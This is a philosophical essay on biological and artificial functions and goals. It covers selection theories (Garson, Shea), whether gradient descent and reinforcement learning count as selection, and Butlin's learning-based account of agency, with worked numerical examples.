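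The philosopher Karen Neander objected that rocks in a pile do affect one another, because the waves rub them together and the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson replies using John Matthewson's measure of *linkage*, which is the number of pairs whose members affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. Suppose ten rocks are piled in rows of four, three, two and one, and each affects only the rocks it touches. Then 18 of the 45 pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. If a population must have a linkage above 0.5, the pile isn't a population. Garson admits that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests one could instead say that the rocks have functions only to a very low degree.

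But this reply depends on the size of the pile. Without the bottom row, six rocks remain and 9 of their 15 pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.6. Three rocks that all touch have a linkage of 1, the highest possible. The waves grind the rocks together the same way in every pile, so it is hard to believe that hardness has a function in the small piles but not in the large one.

Balls on a dented tray are a similar test. If someone shakes a tray with plenty of dents, the balls roll about until they drop into dents, where they tend to stay. Balls in dents keep their places longer than balls on the flat parts, but Garson's restriction excludes this case because one ball's place hardly affects another's chances.

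Now suppose the tray has no rim and only one dent, with room for one ball. Someone puts ten balls of different sizes on the tray and shakes it. A small ball sits deeper in the dent than a large one and is harder to dislodge, so the smallest ball ends up there and the other nine roll off the edge. Only one ball can stay in the dent, so all 45 pairs affect each other and the linkage is 1. Garson describes the rat's muscle fibre in almost the same way, as several synapses competing for one "slot". By his definition, the function of the ball's small size would be to hold it in the dent. But the ball has only settled into an equilibrium, like the ball in the bowl.

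Garson could reply that his theory concerns biological functions, and *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) did require a "biological population". This requirement correctly excludes the tray, but it does so by ruling out lifeless things from the start rather than by identifying a difference in how the process works. It also leaves some doubtful cases among living things. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* discusses organisms of different species, which also compete and so might acquire functions by outlasting one another.

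We could also count only *cumulative* selection, in which each round builds on the results of the last, as in the evolution of the eye. This would exclude the rocks and the balls. But Garson and Papineau are reluctant to require it, because many people would say that the dark wings of the peppered moths in industrial Manchester are for camouflage, even though they spread in a fairly simple change of colour. The winning synapse on a muscle fibre doesn't usually go on to further rounds either.

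Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, accepts that more careful wording would have avoided the problems his earlier statement created, but he still defines functions in terms of populations. His restriction deals with the scattered rocks and the ordinary tray, but the small pile and the single dent suggest that competition is not enough. Unlike the ball, the rat's synapse is part of an animal that learns and keeps itself alive.

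### Shea's task functions

*Functions for Representation* (Shea 2018) makes this kind of difference part of the definition of a *task function*. Shea asks which outcomes count as successes when scientists explain behaviour by inner representations. His answer combines two ideas that earlier theories had treated as rivals, a pattern of behaviour like the one in Nagel's theory and a history like the one in Wright's. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly and has the right history of producing it.

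A system produces an outcome *robustly* if it does so in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. For example, if an experimenter moves a target while a person is reaching for it, the person's arm changes course, even when the person doesn't notice the move. Shea doesn't require the system to use a variety of means to produce the outcome, however. A plant may scatter its seeds in every direction, so that some land in a patch of light wherever the patch is. This can count as robust if the plant releases its seeds in response to several different signs of the season.

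The history must have *stabilised* the behaviour in one of three ways. The outcome may have helped the system's ancestors survive and reproduce, led the system to learn the behaviour, or helped an individual organism stay alive. Learning stabilises reaching for a target, for example. People wearing goggles that shift everything 15 degrees to the left miss the target at first, but they adapt over a series of attempts. When they take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction.

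All three kinds of history can be present at once. A mountain chickadee, a small bird, hides food and returns for it because doing so helped its ancestors, because it learned to, and because the food it found earlier kept it alive. Survival of this last kind isn't selection in Hull's sense or in Garson's, since a meal sustains all of the bird's habits, not only the one that found the food. Shea therefore lets survival confer purposes without requiring any rivals, but only on organisms. The pebble that props up a rock in a stream and the break in Boorse's gas hose also last because of their effects, but they have no stabilised functions because neither is an organism.

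The robustness requirement excludes behaviour that doesn't respond to circumstances. Shea imagines a ball that constantly shakes itself and so reaches the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points. The ball's behaviour isn't robust in his sense, because it shakes in the same way wherever it is.

The ordinary ball in a smooth bowl is harder to exclude on this ground. Shea describes a simple wheeled machine that moves along a line and stops at a point T. It subtracts its measured position r from a stored value t, and the difference t − r determines how fast its wheels turn. He counts reaching T as robust. But the force on the ball, −kx, also depends on its distance from the bottom. Shea could say that the machine, unlike the ball, detects its position, but this is Nagel's idea of separate parts again, which Shea's definition doesn't state.

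The historical requirement excludes the ball, even if robustness does not. The ball doesn't get its tendency to roll to the bottom from earlier balls that reached the bottom and had offspring, from learning, or from having stayed alive by reaching the bottom.

History also determines what counts as a failure. Suppose an earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws together a copy of the wheeled machine, and another accident then changes t, so the machine stops at a different point. Nothing about the machine itself determines whether it now fails to reach its goal or succeeds in reaching a new one. But if there is a power source at T, and the machine has already recharged there a few times, Shea thinks that stopping elsewhere is a failure. This is persuasive, though it doesn't quite fit his definition, since the machine isn't an organism. He has another version that does fit, in which the machine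 learns in a simple way. Its t changes at random until it happens to find power, and recharging then fixes the value.

Shea adds intentional design as an alternative to stabilisation. Engineers could build a robot that finds a power source by many routes and uses the energy to blow itself up. Neither learning nor survival would have stabilised this behaviour, but blowing itself up would be the robot's task function because its makers designed it to do so.

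The different kinds of history can also conflict. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres gains a task function that does not help it survive. Garson makes a similar point about drug addiction, where a brain structure may be doing what neural selection kept it for and still be malfunctioning by evolutionary standards.

### Whether a filter can explain a function

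García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, object to all theories that base functions on selection, including Garson's. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter that does no physical work. Organisms do the work of staying alive and of producing more offspring, antibodies or synapses than survive selection. Selection therefore needs parts that already work. They add that if a heart has its function only because earlier hearts performed theirs, the function of those earlier hearts needs the same explanation, and so on without end.

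The regress doesn't follow, because etiological definitions refer to what earlier hearts *did*, not to what their function was. The first vessel to push blood along did so by chance and needed no function to do it. Pushing blood became a function only when later vessels existed because earlier ones had pushed blood. Selection doesn't explain how a heart works, but an etiological account can leave that to physiology.

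García-Valdecasas and Deacon also repeat an older complaint, that a useful new organ would have no function until selection had acted on it. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable*, accept this consequence and illustrate it with the evolution of the eye. When a light-sensitive area first folded, the animal could detect the direction of light, but this was only a beneficial side effect. Detecting direction became a function once selection had kept the fold for that effect. This is reasonable for the fold, but an animal that used it to swim towards the light would seem to have had a goal from the start.

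The critics propose defining a function by the work an organism does at each moment to maintain itself and reproduce. This definition would exclude the ball without mentioning the past, because a ball stays at the bottom of a bowl without doing any work, while an organism that stops doing this work dies. But it would also exclude the homing torpedo, which does nothing to maintain itself and explodes when it reaches its goal.

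## Whether gradient descent is a selection process

Like the homing torpedo, a trained neural network does nothing to maintain itself. On an etiological account, any purposes it has must come from how it came about, and training by gradient descent produced most of what it does. So it matters whether gradient descent is a kind of selection.

Each step of gradient descent changes the weights w by the rule

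w_new = w − η∇L(w)

Here L is the network's error, usually called the *loss*, and η is the step size. The gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Suppose a network has a single weight w, its loss is w², and w starts at 1. The gradient is 2w = 2, so a step size of 0.1 takes w to 0.8, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64.

### One network and a calculated step

Gradient descent looks very different from natural selection. Rabbits that run from foxes outbreed rabbits that don't, but gradient descent usually trains one network, not a population of slightly different ones. The network has no offspring, because the computer overwrites the old weights. The computer also calculates each step in advance instead of trying out changes to see which ones help. A breeder who wants obedient dogs only has to see which dogs sit when told, whereas gradient descent is more like a surgeon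 who works out how every connection in one dog's brain affects its sitting and adjusts them all a little.

Basic gradient descent keeps the new weight after every step, whether or not the loss fell. In the one-weight example, a step size of 1.1 moves w from 1 to −1.2 and raises the loss from 1 to 1.44. Natural selection, by contrast, would tend to remove a variant that did worse than its parent.

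Hull's definition of selection requires replication, so it seems to exclude gradient descent. Garson's looser definition doesn't clearly include gradient descent either, because he holds that a strengthened connection gains a new function only if it also outcompetes something.

### Effects that explain the weights

The case for calling gradient descent a selection process starts from why a trained model has the weights it has. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), language models "undergo a form of artificial selection" in training, because weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained. "Retained" is not quite accurate, since a training step can change every weight and no configuration survives whole, but patterns among the weights can survive and grow. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) identifies these patterns as the variety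 that selection requires. Training starts from random weights, which in a large network contain many different patterns, and gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce the error and weakens others.

These patterns can even compete. Suppose a network's output is 3a + b, where the weights a and b start at 0, the correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. Changing a affects the output three times as much as changing b by the same amount, so a grows three times as fast. Training with small steps ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, where the output is correct and the gradient is zero. Without a, b would have grown to 1. The growth of a limits the growth of b, much as one synapse on a muscle fibre holds back its neighbours, although b does not disappear.

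The absence of copying seems a weak objection to calling gradient descent a selection process. A programmer could have the computer write each new set of weights to a new file and delete the old one. By Millikan's definition, the new weights would then be a reproduction of the old ones in many respects, because different old weights would have led to correspondingly different new ones. It would be strange if a policy's purposes depended on whether the computer used a new file or overwrote the old one.

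Gradient descent makes changes without first trying them out. This is a more serious objection, but it need not rule out an etiological explanation. The first homing torpedo turned towards ships because engineers had calculated that this would work. A gradient step likewise depends on the effect a change would have, calculated before any network has that change. Unlike the engineers, the computer has no plan for the finished network. It calculates the effect of a very small change, makes the change, and then calculates the next one.

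### A policy with two actions

How much trial there is depends on the kind of training, as a very small example can show. An agent at a junction goes right with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

and otherwise goes left. It starts at w = 0, so p = 0.5. Going right earns a reward of 1, going left earns 0, and the step size is 1.

*Policy-gradient* learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. In its simplest version, the change in w is the reward times the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. For "right" this slope is 1 − p = 0.5. If the agent goes right, w rises by 0.5, and if it goes left, w stays the same because the reward is 0. Each happens half the time, so the average step is 0.25, which raises p to about 0.56.

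This meets many of the conditions in the definitions of selection. The agent tries alternatives, and going right becomes more common because it led to reward. If the reward had been on the left, the same rule would have lowered w by 0.5 each time the agent went left. The agent is like the pigeon that pecks more often at the button that brings food, and in both cases it is hard to say whether one action is a copy of another.

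In supervised learning, a trainer gives the agent the label "right" instead of a reward. The usual loss is −log p, whose slope at w = 0 is −0.5, so w increases by 0.5 and p rises to about 0.62. The agent hasn't moved, but w changes exactly as it would after a rewarded right turn, so nobody could tell from the weights alone whether the agent had tried anything.

The difference is that the change in w depends on the label rather than on the results of going right. If the right-hand path led over a cliff, the label "right" would still raise w by 0.5. The trainer may have chosen the label because going right has good results, but then those results affect training only through the trainer, just as a thermostat's usefulness affects its wiring only through the engineer.

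### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theory describes how the shares of different types in a population change with the *replicator equation*. If type i has share x_i and reproduces at rate f_i, and the population's average rate is F, then

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − F).

With only two types, the share p of the first changes at p(1 − p) times the difference between their rates.

The two-action policy can follow the same equation. Under the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its weights, w rises at a steady rate equal to the difference in reward. In continuous time, this gives

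dp/dt = p(1 − p) × (reward for right − reward for left).

This is the replicator equation with reward in place of reproduction. Here w is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). When the ratio of runners to non-runners in the rabbit population doubled every generation, its logarithm also rose by a fixed amount, about 0.69.

Under the ordinary gradient, p changes at p²(1 − p)², since the reward difference is 1. When p is near zero, the agent seldom goes right, so w rises slowly on average, and a rise in w makes little difference to p. The natural gradient cancels the first effect. A policy that starts by going right 1 per cent of the time takes about 4.6 units of time to reach 50 per cent under the natural gradient and about 108 under the ordinary one.

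*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can slow learning. A learner tries to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the ordinary policy gradient has made tails so unlikely that the learner recovers slowly, and adding a useless third action makes recovery much slower. A one-line change to the algorithm removes the extra probability factor, and the learner then adapts faster. The policies in the paper have a separate weight for each action, which with two actions doubles the speed under the ordinary gradient but leaves the extra factor in place.

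The connection extends to methods used on large models. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives a replicator equation for the continuous-time limit of a form of proximal policy optimisation, a popular reinforcement learning method. The competition between answers is easy to see in GRPO, a newer method. As *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, they all score 0 and the rewards change nothing, just as natural selection has no effect when every variant does equally well.

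*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that GRPO with error-free rewards reduces to "pure selection", which moves probability from below-average answers to above-average ones. But in the paper's equations, plain GRPO still has the extra factor, and the replicator equation appears when training also penalises moving far from the previous policy.

These results counter the objection that gradient descent involves no rivals, at least for reinforcement learning, where the rivals are actions or answers rather than networks. But a process can follow the replicator equation without being selection, because the equation describes how the shares change whether or not anything was tried. If a computer were given both rewards at the junction, it could calculate the natural gradient exactly, and p would follow the same curve even if the agent never moved.

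### Rival policies in one network

A single network can also contain competing policies, each a whole pattern of behaviour. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a simple case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each of a set of multiple-choice questions, then used supervised learning on 1,500 example answers to teach a small language model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly after label A and refuses after label B, while Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

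The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, and rewarded correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from the label. Training on B instead favoured Bob. The reward changed which policy the model used, so the model adopted Alice's refusals after label B along with her correct answers after label A.

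This is a convincing example of selection between alternatives inside one set of weights. It doesn't show that ordinary networks contain such neatly separate policies, and Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect their models to resemble natural cases closely.

They also prove a result about idealised mixtures that shows a difference from natural selection. Suppose policies 1 and 2 have shares of 0.4 and 0.2 and both earn a reward of 1, while a third policy has the remaining 0.4 and earns nothing. Under the replicator equation, policies 1 and 2 grow at the same rate, so policy 1 stays twice as common. Under the ordinary gradient, policy 1 becomes more than twice as common, because the weight behind each policy rises in proportion to the policy's present share. Part of policy 1's final lead therefore comes from its larger initial share rather than from outperforming policy 2.

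### Mutation instead of calculation

We can also compare the two processes by replacing the calculated step with trial and error. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) apply small random mutations to the weights of a single network. They keep any mutation that lowers the loss, and keep one that raises it by ΔL with probability e^(−βΔL), where a larger β makes the test stricter.

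The one-weight case shows why this resembles gradient descent. Let the loss have slope g, and let each mutation move w up or down by a small amount s with equal probability. If g is positive, every downward mutation survives, and an upward one survives with a probability of about 1 − βsg. The average movement is then

−s/2 + (s/2)(1 − βsg) = −(βs²/2)g,

which is a gradient step with step size βs²/2. With g = 2, s = 0.01 and β = 10, for example, upward mutations survive about 82 per cent of the time and the average movement is −0.0009, close to the −0.001 that the formula gives. Whitelam and colleagues prove the general result for any number of weights in the limit of small mutations, with random noise added to the gradient steps. They need no population.

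A similar argument works for many other rules of survival, as long as

(1) the fitness of each genome stays fixed;

(2) genomes are lists of continuous numbers, all of the same length;

(3) mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction;

(4) a single parent leaves one perfect copy and one mutant, only one of them survives, and the mutant's chance rises with its advantage; and

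(5) there is no exchange of genes.

The parts of a mutation at right angles to the gradient are equally likely to point either way, so they cancel on average, leaving a change along the gradient. A large population that mixes its genes freely can replace conditions (4) and (5), provided that each mutation eventually spreads to everyone or dies out without affecting other mutations' chances of spreading. Real evolution often breaks condition (1), because an animal's fitness depends on what the animals around it do.

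Natural selection under these conditions has different noise from stochastic gradient descent as the term is usually used. In stochastic gradient descent, the computer estimates each gradient from a small random sample of the training examples, called a *minibatch*. Suppose that on every example the gradient for one weight is exactly twice the gradient for another. The first weight then moves exactly twice as far as the second, whichever examples the computer draws. Random mutations that are equally likely in every direction would sometimes move the two weights in opposite directions. One could reasonably compare a minibatch to a passing change in the environment, which can also favour certain combinations of traits, but that is a different model of mutation and selection, and the original argument doesn't cover it.

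Any method that compares nearby points without favouring a direction will tend to follow the gradient, because nothing else in the problem picks out a direction. Agreeing on the average direction therefore doesn't make gradient descent and selection the same process. The result does show that blind trial and selection can, on average, move the weights in the same direction as gradient descent. In both cases, the weights move that way because of the effect on the loss. If lightning produced the same weights by accident, their effect on the loss would not explain how they arose.

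In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that Whitelam and colleagues take their survival rule from statistical physics rather than population genetics, and seeks a stricter link between gradient descent and evolution. Grimmer divides a large asexual population into smaller groups and follows the average genome of one lineage. This average takes gradient steps and also drifts at random, by an amount that must match the mutation rate and any change in how varied the group is. Adding this drift turns many standard training methods into simulations of Darwinian evolution, though Adam, a widely used method, also needs a change to how it handles momentum.

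Even with the right drift, gradient descent as engineers normally run it stores only one set of weights. That set represents the average of many imagined individuals, none of which reproduces or dies. Grimmer is right that evolution doesn't depend on any particular material, but it does seem to need actual variants, and a faithful simulation would have to include them.

### Descriptions that also fit the ball

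Some comparisons are so general that they can't distinguish selection from settling. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods by one formula,

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ stands for the traits or weights, f for a force that usually follows the slope of performance, b for extra influences such as momentum, and ξ for noise. M rescales the force. It is a constant in plain gradient descent, but in natural selection it describes the variation in the population, without which selection cannot act.

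Frank shows that the formula holds for a single set of weights as well as for the average of a population, and calls it "simply a notational partition of change". The formula is useful for comparing algorithms, but it also fits a ball sliding to the bottom of a bowl of thick oil. For the ball, θ is position, f is the pull −kx, M is one divided by the friction, and b and ξ are zero. Sharing this form with natural selection therefore doesn't make gradient descent a selection process.

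Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, defines cumulative selection without requiring a population or copying. A system undergoes it if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and a state lasts about as long as the states shortly before it. Arthur's main example is a single lock with 23 letter wheels. Spinning every wheel once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a particular phrase, but leaving each wheel alone once it shows the right letter reduces this to ten minutes at most, on average. A set of ever finer sieves does not meet the definition, because the gravel in it never changes.

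Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent is a selection process. The random choice of examples makes the weights vary, small steps keep each state similar to the one before, and weights close to the best values last longer because the gradient there is small. One objection is that the gradient directs the variation. Arthur replies that selective breeding also controls variation and still counts as selection.

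The lock is a good example of selection without copying, but the definition is too broad for this purpose. If someone keeps jiggling the bowl of oil, the ball meets all three conditions: its position varies randomly, it stays longer near the bottom than high on the side, and it moves only a little from one moment to the next. Arthur also counts the even sex ratio, which Sober used as his example of an equilibrium explanation.

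How long a state lasts is also a poor measure of how well it performs. At the junction, where right is the correct way to go, a policy that goes right 1 per cent of the time lasts much longer than one that goes right half the time, because the ordinary gradient changes the first at a rate of about 0.0001 and the second at 0.0625.

### Darwin and Lamarck in the brain

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with theories that Darwinian selection takes place inside a living brain. Gerald Edelman, who had helped establish that the immune system works by selection, proposed a similar mechanism for the nervous system. In a more recent theory from Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues, patterns of activity multiply, rather than cells or connections. One group of nerve cells passes its pattern to neighbouring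 groups, and patterns that solve a problem better spread further. Hamidi and Deacon accept that these mechanisms are still hypothetical, though simulations suggest they are feasible.

For their purposes, a Darwinian process needs replication with variation, and competition among the results. They liken gradient-based learning instead to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory, in which useful changes arise in response to an organism's needs rather than by random variation. They think both are workable ways to learn, and that a brain could use them side by side.

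Gradient descent can still give things purposes, even though the comparison with Lamarck is apt. Suppose Lamarck had been right about giraffes. Each generation stretched for high leaves because stretching got them leaves, this made their necks a little longer, and their young inherited the longer necks. Giraffes would still have long necks because longer necks had let them reach leaves. By Wright's formula, reaching leaves would be the function of the neck, even though no short-necked rivals had starved.

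Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution can't explain what makes something an agent. They try to explain agency by the work an organism does to maintain itself, as Deacon had done for functions, so their account would again exclude the homing torpedo.

### Training as settling

Textbooks picture gradient descent as a ball rolling downhill, and the mathematics supports the comparison. When the steps are very small, the weights follow an equation of the same form as that of a ball moving through thick oil, with the loss as the height of the landscape. With momentum, the weights can overshoot and swing back, as a ball does in an ordinary bowl. If the ball has no goal, a trained policy might seem to have none either, because it too has settled into equilibrium.

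Training does settle. Each step depends only on the slope at the current weights, not on where the descent leads. A barrier further down the landscape, like the wall glued across the bowl, would make no difference until the weights reached it. So this behavior doesn't require the training process itself to have a low loss as its goal.

But the policy differs from the ball in where its slope comes from. The slope under the ball comes from the shape of the bowl and stays the same whatever rolling leads to. In reinforcement learning, the slope comes from what the agent's behaviour brings about. At the junction, the average push on w is p(1 − p) times the difference between the reward for going right and the reward for going left. This push is 0.25 at the start. Moving the reward to the left-hand path would change it to −0.25, and blocking the right-hand path so that going right no longer reaches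 the reward would reduce it to zero. By contrast, a wall between the ball and the bottom of the bowl leaves the initial pull on the ball unchanged.

Populations also settle into equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, a population of rabbits reaches equilibrium when nearly all of them run from foxes. Running still has a function, because its effects led the population to that equilibrium.

This dependence on consequences separates the policy from the ball, but it isn't enough to identify selection in every case. Rainwater on a bare hillside cuts small channels, and the deeper a channel gets, the more water it collects. The slope that steers the water therefore depends on what earlier water did, and two channels may compete for the same rain. Yet the water doesn't run there in order to deepen the channel. Garson's definition had the same problem with the balls competing for a single dent,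 and considering where the slope comes from doesn't solve it.

In supervised learning, the gradient depends on the network's output and the label. The network's past outputs therefore partly explain its current weights, so a pattern of weights could acquire the function of producing the correct answer. But the gradient doesn't depend on what happens after the network answers. An agent trained only on labels to turn right would have learned the same thing if there had been nothing at the end of the path.

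## Which kinds of training give goals and not only functions

Selection history gives a heart the function of pumping blood, but a heart isn't trying to pump blood in the way that a rabbit is trying to escape from a fox. A lack of flexibility doesn't explain the difference, because a system can have plasticity and persistence as well as a function and still have no goal. An example is a plumb line, the weight on a string that builders use to check whether a wall is upright. Its function is to come to rest vertically, since that is why people make plumb lines and copy earlier ones. It also reaches the vertical from any starting angle, which is plasticity, and returns to it after a knock, which is persistence. Yet it has no more of a goal than any other pendulum.

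Butlin proposes that goals need a particular kind of history. A heart can pump badly because its selection history sets a standard for it, whereas a glacier can't carve out a valley well or badly. A goal sets a standard for the behaviour of a whole system over time, and in Butlin's view only some kinds of learning produce goals. He calls a system with a goal an *agent*, in a minimal sense that doesn't require the system to have the goal in mind as a person might.

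### An image classifier and a game player

Butlin compares two well-known neural networks. One is AlexNet, from 2012, which learned by supervised learning to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. In the trained network, some pattern of activity correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to answer "panda". Training kept the link between the pattern and the answer because the pattern correlates with pandas, so AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for acting for its own purposes. Butlin takes this as a sign that the conditions are too weak. AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

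DQN, from 2015, learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. It took in the pixels on the screen and chose joystick moves, and its reward was the change in the score. Nobody told it the correct move, and each move affected what appeared on the screen next. To score well, it had to learn which moves led to situations where it could score later. AlexNet's trainers, by contrast, gave it the correct answer for each picture, and its answers did not affect which picture came next.

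A move that helps to bring about later reward has *instrumental value*. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if

(1) some of its outputs depend on its inputs because of a process that involves learning, and

Second, this process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it responds to information about how outputs affect later inputs, and that it functions to promote some kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

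An episode might be one game from start to finish.

Butlin starts partly from the fact that researchers already call reinforcement learning systems "agents", which is weak evidence that they are agents. *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, a post about AI risk, objects that the word assumes what needs to be shown and recommends the neutral term "policy". But Butlin's condition doesn't depend on the label, because it refers to how the learning works.

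### How credit reaches an earlier action

DQN keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate some of the way towards correcting the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action that looks best there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for a little less.

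Suppose a game has two rooms. In the first, the player can take a coin, which earns 2 points and ends the game, or a key, which earns nothing but gives access to the second room. There the key opens a chest worth 10 points, and the game ends. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and suppose that every estimate starts at 0 and each correction covers half of the error (a learning rate of 0.5).

The first time the player takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the key's value stays at 0. Opening the chest then gives an error of 10, which raises the chest's value to 5. The next time the player takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the key's value rises to 2.25. Taking the key still earns no points, but the player now prefers it to the coin, whose value can never rise above 2. With more games, the values of the key and the chest approach 9 and 10.

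The player takes the key because of what this leads to two steps later. If the chest had been empty during training, the player would have learned to take the coin. According to Butlin, this kind of explanation applies to the whole system, because only the whole system plays a game from start to finish. A pattern of weights inside it may still have a function.

Other methods can meet the condition. In *Monte Carlo control*, the system plays many complete games, records the total reward that followed each action, and then favours the actions with the highest averages. It never works out which situation an action leads to, but those situations still affect the totals. Other systems learn a model of their surroundings and search ahead through it before acting. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that these systems can do something that may reasonably be called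 acting for reasons.

### Slot machines, maps and hatchlings

In a *bandit problem*, a system repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Each choice affects the reward but not the situation the system faces next. Butlin concludes that systems built for such problems are not generally agents. This would exclude the policy that learned to go right at a junction, because its episodes end after one choice.

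That seems too strict. A pigeon that learns which of two buttons releases food appears to peck the button for the sake of the food. Butlin can reply that a pigeon's brain also learns longer sequences, but a simpler creature that learned only from immediate results would still seem to want those results. Räz (2016) is less strict in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, arguing that a system gains control of its behaviour from its designers by learning. In one of Räz's examples, an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and a program learns what the arrows mean so that it can block the attack. If the attacker's moves don't depend on the program's, this is a bandit problem with signals, yet Räz attributes a rudimentary form of agency to such a learner.

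Butlin has a good reason for the stricter condition, however. Suppose engineers trained AlexNet by giving it a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Labelling pictures would then be a bandit problem, and AlexNet could end up with much the same policy as before. If every bandit learner has a goal, then this version of AlexNet has one too, although it still only sorts pictures. Butlin's condition avoids this result because it requires a system to learn to use means to an end, but it also misses simple creatures that have an end and learn no means to it.

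The learning requirement also excludes a robot programmed to take an efficient path through one particular maze. Its outputs have instrumental value, but it learned none of them. Butlin also excludes programs that plan with a map their programmers gave them, because such programs have little independence from what the programmers knew. By the same reasoning, a homing torpedo has no goal, and neither does a newly hatched turtle that crawls straight to the sea, since it has had no time to learn the way. Butlin leaves biological cases for later work, but the turtle suggests that condition (1) is too strong.

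Weakening condition (1) to allow natural selection would make the turtle qualify, but the heart might qualify too. A heart beats faster or slower in response to signals from the nerves, and its beating affects the signals that reach it later. Natural selection favoured hearts for their contribution to survival and reproduction over a whole lifetime, much as Monte Carlo control favours actions for their contribution to a whole game. So it isn't clear that sensitivity to instrumental value separates the turtle from the heart. Unlike the heart, the turtle moves about in a world where different movements lead to different situations, but that is a fact about the turtle now rather than about its history.

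Butlin's proposal therefore works better as a sufficient condition for having goals than as a necessary one. If training has passed credit back through sequences of actions, there is a good case that the resulting system does some things as a means to other things. Systems without such training may have goals for other reasons, especially if they can compare outcomes before they act.

### Frozen systems and mimics

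Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough, and its weights then stay fixed. Butlin prefers to judge whether such a system is an agent by what caused its outputs, not by whether it can still learn. A frozen DQN is therefore still an agent, because it moves as it does as a result of its training. A new network that moves at random is not yet an agent, and becomes one gradually as learning explains more of what it does. Butlin also considers basing agency on present reasoning, which could count the Swampman as an agent straight away. But neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it produces an output, so it would be hard to distinguish them this way.

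Suppose an engineer records DQN's moves on a very large number of screens and uses supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. Butlin denies that this mimic is an agent. Its learning rule compares each of its moves with the recorded one, regardless of where the move leads. The contents of the chest explain why the mimic takes the key, but only because those contents helped to produce the recordings.

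If the imitation is perfect and both networks are frozen, they play every game in the same way. Neither would adjust if someone emptied the chest. Butlin can accept that nobody could tell them apart by watching, because on his theory they differ in how they were trained.

But the mimic shares much of the relevant history with DQN. If the chest had been empty while DQN was learning, DQN would have learned to take the coin, the recordings would have shown it doing so, and the mimic would take the coin too. By Millikan's definition, the mimic's policy is a reproduction of DQN's. An engineer could also have copied DQN's weights onto a second computer. That copy would never have learned anything itself, but it would be odd to say that it plays without a goal while the original has one. Training on recordings is a slower and less exact way to copy a policy. Butlin is right that the mimic's own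 training was not sensitive to instrumental value, but it preserved the results of DQN's training, which was.

### How companies train language models

Butlin (2022) also denied that language models such as GPT-3, in their basic form, are agents. These models learned to predict the next word of existing texts. The texts continued the same way whatever the model predicted, so it could not learn to influence its later inputs. When people use such a model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but its training never rewarded it for choosing one word in order to make a later one possible.

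*instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that models trained purely to predict have no apparent incentive to develop ways of acting on the world that span more than one prediction. For example, such a model could make its task easier by steering a text into endless repetition, but next-word training does not favour this.

Leading models now get further training. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, describes two kinds of reinforcement learning. One shapes a model's values, and the other makes it better at reasoning and at "pursuing goals over extended periods of time". In the second kind, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, developers give the model mathematical proofs, programming problems with tests, and puzzles with definite solutions, and reward it when a check shows that its result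 is right.

Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program and receives a reward of 1 if the program then passes its tests and 0 otherwise. In half of its attempts, the model first runs the program to see the error message, and 60 per cent of these succeed. In the other half, it starts editing at once, and 20 per cent succeed. The average reward is 0.4, so attempts that begin by running the program score 0.2 above it on average, and the others score 0.2 below. A method such as GRPO will therefore make the model run the program first more often. Running the program brings no reward by itself, but it becomes more common because it gives the model an input that helps it succeed later.

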